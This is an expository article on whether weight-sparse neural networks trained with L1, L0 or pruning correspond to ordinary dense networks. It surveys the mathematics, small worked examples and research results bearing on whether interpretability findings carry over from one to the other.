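# Do sparse neural networks correspond to dense ones, and can an explanation of one be carried to the other?

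## The claim and what it could mean

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to lower the training loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss.

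Ordinary training produces a dense network, in which almost every weight is nonzero. In a sparse network, most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight passes nothing on, so a diagram of the network can omit that connection without losing anything. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts dense networks, where a single neuron connects to thousands of others, with sparse ones, where it connects to a few dozen. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, would much rather work with a few dozen connections per neuron.

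One way to make a network sparse is to train it with an L1 penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The claim is that one can map the sparse network onto a dense network of similar structure, trained without the penalty, and so learn about the dense network by studying the sparse one. Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) came close to stating this full claim in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, where they proposed that all good solutions to a task share one "skeleton" of important weights, which an L1 penalty should expose.

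One version of the claim is true but useless. Replacing each zero weight in a sparse network with a small enough random number makes the network dense and hardly changes its outputs. Every sparse network therefore corresponds to some dense networks, but nobody trained those networks or uses them. The claim is interesting only for dense networks that ordinary training produces from their own random initialization.

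### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

Write L(w) for the training loss and w₁, w₂, … for the weights. Training with an L1 penalty minimises

L(w) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

where λ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, put a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a linear model, and observed that the limit tends to make some coefficients exactly 0 and "hence gives interpretable models".

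A single weight is enough to see why. Suppose the loss is ½(w − a)², so that without a penalty the best value of w is a. With the penalty, the quantity to minimise is ½(w − a)² + λ|w|. For positive w its slope is w − a + λ, which vanishes at w = a − λ, and that is a positive number only if a is larger than λ. For negative w the same reasoning gives w = a + λ, which works only if a is below −λ. If a lies anywhere between −λ and λ, the quantity rises in both directions from zero, and the minimum sits at w = 0 exactly. In one formula:

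best w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

When λ = 0.5, a weight with a = 0.3 goes to zero, where the total loss is 0.045, compared with 0.15 if the weight stayed at 0.3. A weight with a = 2 shrinks to 1.5, where the total loss is 0.875, compared with 1 if it stayed at 2.

With a squared penalty, λw² (an L2 penalty), the minimum is at a/(1 + 2λ). For the same λ this gives 0.15 and 1, so both weights halve and neither becomes zero. This is because the slope of w² is 2w, so the push towards zero fades as the weight shrinks. The slope of |w| has the same size however small w is, so its push stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

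Ryan Tibshirani and Wasserman's *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* also solves the one-weight problem for an L0 penalty, which adds a flat λ for any nonzero weight, whatever its size. The solution leaves the weight unchanged if |a| is above √(2λ) and otherwise sets it to zero. With λ = 0.5, that threshold is 1.

| Best value without a penalty | With L2 penalty | With L1 penalty | With L0 penalty |
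|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

In a real network the weights interact, so no weight has a fixed a of its own. But a more general rule holds at a minimum of the penalised loss, where a weight can be zero only if moving it would change the training loss at a rate of λ or less.

Plain gradient descent has trouble reaching that minimum. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) ran it on an L1-penalised linear problem whose exact answer they knew, and it never reached a sparse solution. The absolute value has a kink at zero, where the weight should settle, and a step of finite length tends to carry a small weight past zero and the next step to carry it back. The common remedy is to delete all weights below some cut-off after training. Ziyin and Wang instead write each weight as a product u·v and put an ordinary squared penalty, κ(u² + v²), on the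 two factors. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals 2κ|uv|, an L1 penalty on the weight itself. The new loss has no kink, so gradient descent can handle it.

They also remark that sparsity in deep learning is almost never based on L1, because there was no method that worked. Much of the evidence on whether sparse and dense networks correspond comes from networks that researchers made sparse in other ways, and a result under one constraint may not hold under another.

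### Other constraints, and other things that can be sparse

An L0 constraint limits the number of nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed one on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Unlike an L1 penalty, this limit does not shrink the remaining weights. It also differs slightly from the table's flat penalty for each nonzero weight. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that in linear regression the penalised and limited forms of L1 are equivalent, but some solutions under an L0 limit cannot be obtained with any L0 penalty.

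Both L1 and L0 act on weights, which are fixed once training ends. Activations change with every input, and they can also be sparse, with only a few neurons active on any one input and a different few on the next. A network with sparse activations may have no zero weights at all. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are easy to confuse because some researchers impose both. Gao and colleagues' models allow one in four activations to be nonzero, a mild limit compared with the one on their weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of these researchers, adds a third notion, circuit sparsity, in which most features (the properties of the input that a network represents) have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity produces circuit sparsity automatically if we treat the sparse network's individual neurons and channels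 as its features.

Attention can be sparse too. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. Each such transfer is an attention edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a gate on every edge in two trained models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, then trained them further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original value. On average, 0.22% of the edges remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. The procedure doesn't push weights to zero, so both models are still dense by the definition above.

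### Why anyone wants a correspondence

In 2020 a group of researchers tried to interpret an entire sparse network. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 26,432 weights, and it got more than 95% of test images right. They made it sparse by pruning rather than with an L1 penalty. They deleted weights, reset the remaining ones to their starting values, and trained the network again. With 539 weights left, about 2% of the original, it still scored 90.5%. They then drew all the remaining multiplications and additions as a graph.

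The graph had 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, and it was still hard to learn anything from it. Drawing the incoming weights of each first-layer neuron as a picture helped, since those weights attach directly to pixels. This also removed the reason to prune the first layer. The version with an unpruned first layer kept about 95% of its weights, scored 93.5%, and was much easier to follow. For example, it was possible to see that the output for the digit 2 was a constant, so the network classified an image as a 2 whenever the evidence for every other digit was weak enough. The number of nonzero weights was evidently a poor guide to how readable the network was. The method also did badly on convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights all over an image. Even after heavy pruning, the graph for a single output had 1,659 nodes.

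One reader objected that if the aim is a digit classifier people can read, it would make more sense to train a decision tree, whose operations are readable from the start. This objection is hard to answer if the sparse network is considered by itself, because the tree and the pruned network are both readable models of the same task, and the tree may well be easier to read. The sparse network has an advantage only if we can learn something about other neural networks from it, which requires it to correspond to them.

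The case that sparse networks can be interpreted has since become stronger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in transformers whose training forces most weights to zero. The same does not hold for dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m.

But companies deploy dense networks, and the computation that sparse ones need makes that unlikely to change. Gao and colleagues say their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use, and they do not expect to train the most capable models this way. They would therefore like to know that the circuits in sparse models are "mechanistically analogous" to those in dense ones. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections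 that is said to carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark.

### Five senses of "correspond"

"Analogous" and "can be mapped onto" are both vague. A correspondence between a sparse and a dense network could mean at least five things, and each needs its own test.

| Sense | Test | What an interpreter would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Give both networks the same inputs, including some unlike the training data, and compare the answers. | The sparse network would predict how the dense one behaves, though not why. |
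| Low-loss path | Change the weights of one network gradually into those of the other, and check that the training loss stays nearly constant. | One could follow a known mechanism through the networks in between and see whether it survives. |
| Same components in use | Disable the neurons or attention heads of both networks one at a time, and check whether the same ones matter. | The sparse network would show where in the dense one to look. |
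| Same algorithm in different components | Work out the steps in the sparse network, then intervene in the dense one to see whether it goes through the same steps. | The explanation would carry over, although each part would have to be found again. |
| Translatable activations | Convert one network's activations at some layer into the other's, let the other finish the computation, and compare results. | One could plan a change in the readable network and carry it out in the dense one. |

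Agreement in outputs is the easiest kind of correspondence to measure and the least informative. Suppose one network tests whether a number is divisible by nine by dividing it, and another does so by adding up its digits. They agree on every input, but an explanation of the second network would be false of the first. Interpretability researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what the network itself computes and doesn't merely reproduce its outputs, so two networks with identical outputs can still need different explanations.

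A low-loss path may not be stronger evidence, even though the network changes only a little at each step and keeps working throughout. A network with room for both methods could start by dividing, build the digit-adding method in unused neurons, and then shift from one to the other while the loss stays flat.

We can ask whether two networks use the same components only if we can say which component of one corresponds to which component of the other. This is possible when the sparse network is made from the dense one. Draye and colleagues, for instance, listed the attention heads that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a copying task, both in the original GPT-2 and in the version with sparse attention. The heads are labeled the same way in both models, so the two lists can be compared, and the sparse model's list was much shorter. Networks trained separately have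 no such shared labels. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ such orderings, and nothing in training makes two runs arrive at the same one. Two networks can therefore use exactly the same algorithm even when a comparison of their components finds no match.

Most people who hope to learn about dense networks from sparse ones probably have a shared algorithm in mind. This is also the hardest sense of correspondence to test, because whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail one uses to describe the steps. For example, "finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type" might be true of both networks while every more detailed description is true of only one.

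Translation between activations avoids that problem, because nobody has to describe the algorithm first. But a powerful enough translator could reconstruct the original input from one network's activations and then run the early layers of the other network itself, so translation would succeed between almost any two networks that solve the task. Success is therefore stronger evidence that the networks correspond when the translator is simpler. Gao and colleagues train pairs of nearly linear maps, which they call bridges. The dense-to-sparse bridge applies a linear map and then keeps only the largest values, and the sparse-to-dense bridge is linear.

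## What mathematics shows about penalised and unpenalised solutions

An L1 penalty changes what training minimises, but not the training loss itself. If a sparse network has as low a training loss as a dense one, it is also a solution of the unpenalised problem. So we learn little about dense networks from a proof that the unpenalised problem has a sparse solution. Large networks can fit their training data equally well with many different sets of weights. Whether sparse and dense networks correspond depends on which of these sets training finds with the penalty and which it finds without it.

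A model with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit it exactly. These weights form a straight line on a graph with w₁ and w₂ as axes, and the training loss, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 2)², is zero everywhere on that line.

| How we choose the weights | w₁ | w₂ | Share of the output from the first input |
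|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), no penalty | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Exact fit with the smallest L1 sum | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Minimum with an L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Training on from (0, 0.95) without the penalty | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1% |

Without a penalty, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), because the second input is twice the first. Starting from zero, it reaches the line of exact fits at (0.4, 0.8), the point on the line with the smallest sum of squared weights. Among exact fits, the L1 sum is smallest at (0, 1), because a unit of w₂ adds as much to that sum as a unit of w₁ but twice as much to the output. The L1-penalised solution falls slightly short of the line because the penalty also shrinks w₂, the only nonzero weight.

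The dense fit (0.4, 0.8) and the sparse fit (0, 1) have the same output on the training example, and the line between them is a low-loss path. But they do not use the same components. Setting w₁ to zero lowers the dense model's output from 2 to 1.6 and leaves the sparse model's unchanged. Someone who studied only the sparse model would conclude that the first input doesn't matter, which is false of the dense one. The two models' outputs can also differ on other inputs. When the first input is 3 and the second is 0, the dense model outputs 1.2 and the sparse model outputs 0.

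The model in the last row is also dense, and it nearly matches the sparse one because its training started there. A dense network obtained by training a sparse one further is therefore weak evidence about dense networks that were never sparse. Networks that were never sparse can also differ from each other. Starting from (0.5, −0.2), unpenalised gradient descent ends at (0.88, 0.56), where the first input supplies 44% of the output instead of 20%.

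### Networks that differ only in their description

Because of symmetries in a real network, two very different sets of weights can compute the same function on every input. A comparison of a sparse network with a dense one has to allow for this.

The simplest symmetry is permutation, the reordering of a layer's neurons. It doesn't change the L1 sum, so the penalty doesn't make separate training runs arrive at the same order.

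A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights therefore doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The L1 sum depends on the scale of these weights, so training with the penalty settles on a particular scale. This does not undermine a correspondence between sparse and dense networks, because rescaling never turns a zero weight into a nonzero one.

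Rotation causes more trouble. Suppose a hidden layer has two linear units, each copying one of two inputs. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, the units compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and the next layer can undo the rotation. The squares of the first layer's weights add up to 2 before and after, so an L2 penalty doesn't favour either version. Their absolute values add up to 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after, so an L1 penalty favours the unrotated version.

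A dense network could thus hold exactly the same quantities as a sparse one even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. Disabling one unit of the rotated layer damages the information about both inputs. To find the match, we would have to compare directions in activation space, using a change of basis. Linear translators like Gao and colleagues' sparse-to-dense bridges can account for the rotation because it is a linear map.

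ReLU layers don't have this symmetry, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Superposition (representing more features than a layer has dimensions) can still spread a feature over several neurons. In a transformer, the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result, nearly has the symmetry.

### Weight decay already favours few neurons

Dense networks are usually trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty. We saw that an L2 penalty on a single weight never makes it zero, but because of the rescaling symmetry, it can make all of a neuron's weights zero.

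Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and one outgoing weight a. Its L2 cost is ½(a² + ‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared incoming weights. Rescaling by c turns this into ½(a²/c² + c²‖w‖²) while the network computes the same function, so training can lower the cost for free until the two terms are equal. The minimum is

|a|‖w‖.

Summed over all neurons, this is an L1 penalty with one absolute value per neuron instead of one per weight. It can remove whole neurons, but it doesn't push the individual incoming weights of the remaining neurons to zero, so a network with few neurons left can still be dense.

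The same calculation for a real L1 penalty starts from |a|/c + c‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights, and its minimum is

2√(|a|‖w‖₁).

If we replace one neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, the total penalty stays the same under weight decay, but under L1 the square root makes it rise by a factor of √2. So one neuron in a sparse network may correspond to a group of neurons in a dense one. The two networks would then implement the same algorithm with different components, and we could recover the sparse version by merging the group.

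*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) made the link to L1 exact for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For a fixed training set, each neuron is on for some examples and off for others, and only finitely many on-off patterns are possible. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron's output on the training data is a linear function of its weights. Pilanci and Ergen therefore give each possible pattern two weight vectors, one for neurons that add to the output and one for neurons that subtract from it. Training then becomes a large linear regression, with constraints that keep each vector consistent with its pattern.

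In this regression, weight decay becomes a penalty on the sum of the vectors' lengths. This is a group version of the Lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty), and it sets entire vectors to zero. At least one of the best solutions needs at most one more neuron than there are training examples. The regression and the original training problem have the same minimum, and any solution of the regression can be converted directly into a network.

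The theorem assumes that the network has at least as many neurons as this solution needs. It also describes the global minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. Solving the regression instead is rarely practical, because the number of patterns can be enormous. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs, Pilanci and Ergen's upper bound is about 4 × 10²⁵. They suggest working with a random sample of patterns.

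With weight decay, the best solution may not be unique, since merging two neurons whose incoming weights point the same way leaves the penalised loss unchanged. So even a perfectly trained network may have many more neurons than it needs.

### What happens with a single input

We can see how much freedom weight decay leaves by looking at a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one input. The function it computes is made of connected straight segments, and each neuron adds a bend. A neuron that outputs a·max(wx + b, 0), where b is its bias, changes the slope by |aw| at x = −b/w.

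Suppose the training data are the four points (−1, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4). One neuron can fit them with a bend of 2 at x = 1, and two neurons can fit them with bends of 1 at x = 0 and x = 2. The two functions agree at all four points but differ between x = 0 and x = 2. At x = 1, for example, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. After the best rescaling, their penalties are as follows.

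| Penalty | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, biases not penalised | 2 | 2 |
| Weight decay, biases penalised too | 2.83 | 3.24 |
| L1 on the weights, biases not penalised | 2.83 | 4 |

If weight decay leaves out the biases, the penalty depends only on the total change of slope, so splitting one bend into ten or a thousand smaller ones doesn't increase it. Under L1, each bend adds a penalty proportional to the square root of its change of slope, so the total is lower when a single neuron makes the whole bend.

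*Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) studies a family of penalties that includes both cases. Each penalty is the sum of |aw|ᵖ over all neurons, where p = 1 gives weight decay without biases and p = ½ gives the L1 penalty, apart from a factor of 2. The networks fit N data points exactly and may add a straight line without penalty. The paper proves that for any p below 1, the network with the smallest penalty computes a function with at most N − 2 bends, and that this function is also among those that minimise the penalty for p = 1.

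In this setting, therefore, every function with the smallest L1 penalty also has the smallest weight-decay penalty. This is the most favourable theoretical result for a correspondence, because it places the sparse solution among the best dense ones. The reverse doesn't hold, since some functions with the smallest weight-decay penalty have arbitrarily many bends. The theorem also doesn't show that training will choose the sparse solution.

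L1 doesn't always find the fewest neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak guarantee that an ℓp penalty does so only when p is below a threshold that depends on the data. This threshold may be lower than ½, and they know of no efficient way to compute it. With several inputs, they still prove that a small enough p gives the fewest nonzero incoming weights and biases, but their proof that the solution also minimises the L1 penalty covers only a single input.

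The middle row of the table comes from *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023). When weight decay includes the bias, the penalty on a neuron is |a|√(w² + b²), which equals |aw|√(1 + x²) for a bend at x. The penalty therefore grows as the bend moves away from zero. The factor √(1 + x²) also curves upwards, so splitting a bend into two, one on either side, increases the total penalty. Boursier and Flammarion prove that only one function has the lowest penalty, again for networks that may add a straight line without penalty. This function also has the fewest possible bends, provided the data never curve the same way over six or more consecutive points.

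Networks with 200 hidden neurons were then trained by gradient-based methods. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty excluded them, the neurons' bends were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. However, when the starting weights were small, both penalties gave sparse functions.

Boursier and Flammarion point out that a network like this can keep many nonzero neurons that line up in a few groups, so that it computes the same function as a much smaller network. It is still dense by an ordinary count of nonzero weights. This is good evidence that a dense network can have a simple sparse equivalent, though only for networks with one input and one hidden layer.

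### Sparse solutions without a sparsity penalty

The step from squares to absolute values works for any product of two factors, including the u·v that replaces each weight in Ziyin and Wang's *spred*. With penalty strength κ = 0.1, both factors of w₂ in the two-weight model end near 0.975, and their product is 0.95, the L1 solution for λ = 0.2.

Ziyin and Wang prove that, for any differentiable loss, this holds for local minima as well as for the best solution. Every local minimum of the factored problem gives a local minimum of the L1 problem, and every local minimum of the L1 problem comes from at least one in the factored problem. Factoring therefore adds no bad solutions, but training can still end in one that the L1 problem already had.

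The method also works on deep networks. Ziyin and Wang trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on the image collection CIFAR-10, and it reached 93% accuracy with or without this method. With the L1 penalty, it stayed above 90% when they kept only one weight in 500. They could also start from a trained dense network by splitting each weight w into two factors of size √|w|. This reproduces the dense network exactly, and training then continues from there. They did this with ResNet50, a larger image classifier, and made it 80% sparse. These experiments compare accuracy, so they show at most that the sparse and dense networks have similar outputs.

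Writing each weight as a product of two factors can lead to sparse solutions even without a penalty. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so small weights grow slowly and large ones grow quickly. A weight that becomes large early can fit the data before the others have grown much.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for a diagonal linear network, a linear model whose every coefficient is built from its own factors. They write each coefficient as u² − v² and start all the factors at the same value α, so the coefficients start at zero. If training fits the data exactly, their theorem says which fit it reaches. For w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, the result is

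w₁ = 2α² sinh(ν), w₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν),

where ν is the number that makes the fit exact. The function sinh is nearly linear for small ν and grows exponentially for large ν. A large α needs only a small ν, which gives almost the same 1:2 ratio as ordinary gradient descent. A small α needs a large ν, so w₂ takes over.

| Starting size α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
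| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The weight w₁ never becomes exactly zero, so all three models are dense. But the last one is practically the L1 solution, and an explanation of the sparse model would be nearly right for it.

It works this well because the second input is twice as large as the first. If the second input were only 1.1 times as large and the target were 1.1, the smallest-L1 fit would still be (0, 1), but α would have to be about 10⁻¹¹ to get w₁ down to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues prove that in some problems α has to be exponentially small. With three or more factors per coefficient, α does not have to be nearly as small.

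The match with L1 can also hold during training. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) studies training that starts from tiny factors. It shows that the coefficients, averaged from the start of training to a given moment, solve an L1 problem with penalty strength 1/s, where s is the training time up to that moment in suitable units. The penalty therefore weakens as training continues.

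In the example, w₂ stays at zero until s = 0.25 and then jumps to 1. Its average up to s = 5 is 4.75/5 = 0.95, which is the solution for λ = 1/5. The match is exact if the solution multiplied by s never reverses direction as s grows. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 small random problems, and the match was approximate in the rest. The penalised solution corresponds to an average, so no single saved copy of the network needs to equal it.

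It is less clear whether networks in practice start with small enough weights. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* reports experiments with deep nonlinear networks in which standard starting sizes were right at the edge of the range where training behaves like a linear model with fixed features and loses its preference for sparse solutions. Greater width also moves a network towards that range. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) notes that making a layer k times as wide has the same effect as multiplying the starting size by √k.

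According to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), very unequal factors can bring back the dense solution even when their overall scale is small. But *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* finds that in classification, long enough training leads to the sparse kind of solution from any starting size, though this can take far longer than anyone trains.

### Beyond shallow networks

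Most of these theorems concern either one hidden layer or a linear model with factored weights. *A Library of Mirrors*, by Zeger, Wang and colleagues, extends the Lasso equivalence to deeper networks, but only for data with one input variable and for special designs such as many parallel branches with one neuron per layer. For standard deep networks, the convex problem this method produces can have a different minimum from the training problem, so the proof doesn't apply.

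The theory does describe real training within those designs. A deeper network can bend at mirror images of the data points as well as at the points themselves, and the same mirrored bends appeared when Zeger and colleagues trained such networks with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, the Lasso solution needs three features with two layers, two with three layers and one with four. The sparse description of a dataset therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data, so a sparse network may be a poor guide to a dense one of a different shape.

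Work since then has mostly covered shallow networks. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) applies Pilanci and Ergen's theorem to networks with one input and one hidden layer to determine when the best solutions are connected. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) shows that when random data come from a sparse one-hidden-layer network, training can recover that network's weights. The training enforces an L0 constraint by repeatedly deleting all but the largest weights, so the result does not directly apply to L1 penalties or dense training. Berthier says that nobody knows how to describe the solutions that unpenalised training favours in networks more complex than diagonal ones.

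A further difficulty is that language models are usually trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with its own form of weight decay. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so all weights move at similar speeds. In the example with two weights, the second gradient is always twice the first. The division removes this difference, so both weights grow equally from zero and reach the line at (0.67, 0.67). A third of the output then comes from the first input, compared with a fifth under ordinary gradient descent and none in the L1 solution.

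AdamW's weight decay does not act as an L2 penalty either. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if training on the full dataset converges, it converges to a point that meets the usual conditions for a minimum when the size of each weight is limited to 1 divided by the weight decay coefficient. A coefficient of 1.5 limits each weight to 0.67, which leaves (0.67, 0.67) as the only exact fit. A more typical coefficient of 0.1 gives a limit of 10, which allows both (0.67, 0.67) and the sparse fit (0, 1), so the theorem doesn't settle whether training would find a sparse fit.

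## Small L1 experiments and low-loss paths

Theory leaves open whether an L1 penalty leads a real network to the same kind of solution as ordinary training. Udell and colleagues tested this in a research sprint of a week and a half. They expected the penalty to turn two separately trained image classifiers into nearly the same sparse network, but it didn't. They based this prediction on an argument about low-loss paths, which other researchers have studied much more thoroughly.

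### The skeleton argument

Udell and colleagues define a network's skeleton as the weights and neurons whose removal would sharply raise the loss. They argue that all good solutions to a task share one skeleton.

1. A large network has many more weights than its task requires, so its best solutions are not isolated points in weight space. They form one connected plateau, a "Rashomon ridge", on which the loss is equally low everywhere.
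2. We can therefore get from any good solution to any other in small steps that leave the loss unchanged.
3. Small steps at constant loss cannot replace the network's internal machinery. A switch to a very different method would lead through hybrids that don't work, so it would take either a large jump or a temporary rise in the loss.
4. All networks on the plateau therefore share their machinery. An L1 penalty moves a network along the plateau to its sparsest point, where only the skeleton remains.

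The ridge's name is a reason to doubt this claim, which implies that an explanation of one sparse network would apply to every well-trained dense network for the same task. The name comes from Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect". *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) explains that this effect occurs when many models predict equally well but process the data in substantially different ways.

### The experiment

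Udell and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) without an L1 penalty. They then trained copies of both networks for another 100 to 400 epochs with a penalty of strength λ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For comparison, they also trained with the penalty from the start. This gave 14 networks. From each of these they made three more by deleting all weights smaller than 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05, for a total of 56. With one exception, neither the penalty nor the pruning harmed performance on CIFAR-10 much.

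There is no standard measure of how similar two networks are, so they compared answers on unfamiliar inputs. They showed all 56 networks the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. Training on frogs and planes puts no direct pressure on a network's answers to digits, but two identical networks would still give identical answers. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine similarity of the prediction vectors A and B,

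A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Nearly all pairs scored above 0.6. The exception was a version of the second network with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the highest pruning threshold, which had also become worse at CIFAR-10. If the penalty had exposed a shared skeleton, versions of the first network should have become increasingly similar to versions of the second, but the scores showed no such trend. Udell and colleagues call the result negative and conclude that at least one of their premises is wrong.

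A similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret because the experiment included no unrelated networks for comparison. If the vectors contain probabilities for the ten classes, even unrelated networks will have a positive score, since probabilities are never negative. Two networks that chose their ten probabilities completely at random for every digit would score about 0.55, or about 0.1 if they instead put all the probability on one random class each time.

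Even a high score would not have been evidence of a shared skeleton, since two networks might mistake most digits for planes for different reasons. A low score would show only that the networks were not nearly identical, since two networks could have the same important connections with somewhat different weights and answer differently on digits.

The penalty may also have been too weak. If a weight affects the loss only through the L1 penalty, plain gradient descent shrinks it by λ times the learning rate (the step size) at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 400 steps per epoch, for example, such a weight would shrink by only 0.008 over 200 epochs at λ = 10⁻⁶, and by 0.12 over 300 epochs at λ = 10⁻⁵. Udell and colleagues report that their networks became substantially smaller, but they don't say how many weights remained.

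The experiment did provide some evidence of a more modest correspondence between each sparse network and the dense network it came from. The loss hardly changed during training with the penalty, so the training run was roughly a low-loss path. Longer training with the penalty also produced smaller networks that still answered similarly to the unpruned originals on digits.

### A second network in the spare neurons

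In a comment on Udell and colleagues' post, Charlie Steiner objected to the claim that machinery cannot change along the plateau, because a network could shift to an entirely different model in its unused neurons, as in the earlier example of divisibility by nine. Gradient descent would rarely produce the networks in between, but the argument is about which paths exist, so the objection still applies.

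It is easy to check that Steiner's construction works. A neuron with zero outgoing weights has no effect on the output, so we can change its incoming weights freely. We use this freedom to build network B in the spare neurons of network A. Then we multiply A's final outgoing weights by 1 − t and B's by t, and increase t from 0 to 1. The output is

(1 − t)·f_A(x) + t·f_B(x),

where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the two networks. The usual loss functions are convex in the output, which means that the loss of a weighted average is never higher than the weighted average of the losses. If A and B have equally low loss, so does every network in between, whatever methods the two use.

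Udell and colleagues had considered such "multi-skeletal" models in a footnote, arguing that a network trained to optimality cannot have an unused second skeleton, because using that skeleton could reduce the loss further. But a second skeleton that gives the same answers as the first cannot reduce a loss that is already as low as possible. And if using both does lower the loss, then the best networks have two skeletons, which also counts against the claim that they all share one. In reply to Steiner, Park conceded, "I think you totally could do this".

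Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already proved a version of this for networks with many layers, in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*. They assume that we can remove half the neurons in each layer and rescale the others without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. Any two networks that meet this condition have a path between them on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε. The path reduces each network to half of its neurons, builds the second network in the half that the first no longer uses, and then shifts gradually from the first to the second. The two networks need not share any mechanism.

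Another of their theorems is even closer to the skeleton proposal. It constructs a path between two networks that tolerate noise in their activations, and the path passes through a third, much narrower network. In their experiments with digit classifiers that had 32 filters per layer (filters are the convolutional counterpart of neurons), a third network with at most six filters per layer was enough. The theorem allows any narrow network that does the task well, so the third network need not be a skeleton that the other two share. A low-loss path from a dense network to a small one is therefore poor evidence that the small one explains the dense one.

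These paths keep the training loss low, but an L1 penalty can rise along them. One neuron with a single bend can fit the four data points from the previous section, and so can two neurons with two smaller bends. A network with three neurons can change gradually from the first fit to the second with zero training loss throughout, but the L1 penalty starts at 2.83, rises to 4.90 two thirds of the way along, and ends at 4.

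In this example, L1 training can avoid the hill. Starting from the two-neuron fit, it can slide the bend at x = 0 to x = 1, making it larger while the other bend shrinks to zero. The fit stays exact and the penalty falls from 4 to 2.83. A larger network may have no such path, and L1 training could then end at different skeletons depending on the dense network it started from. This would be consistent with Udell and colleagues' findings.

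### Whether good solutions form one plateau

The other doubtful premise is that all good solutions are connected. Buck, commenting on a related post from the same research programme, gave a counterexample. Suppose a network with two ReLU neurons must output the positive parts of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Either neuron can handle either input, so there are two perfect solutions, but we cannot move continuously from one to the other without making errors.

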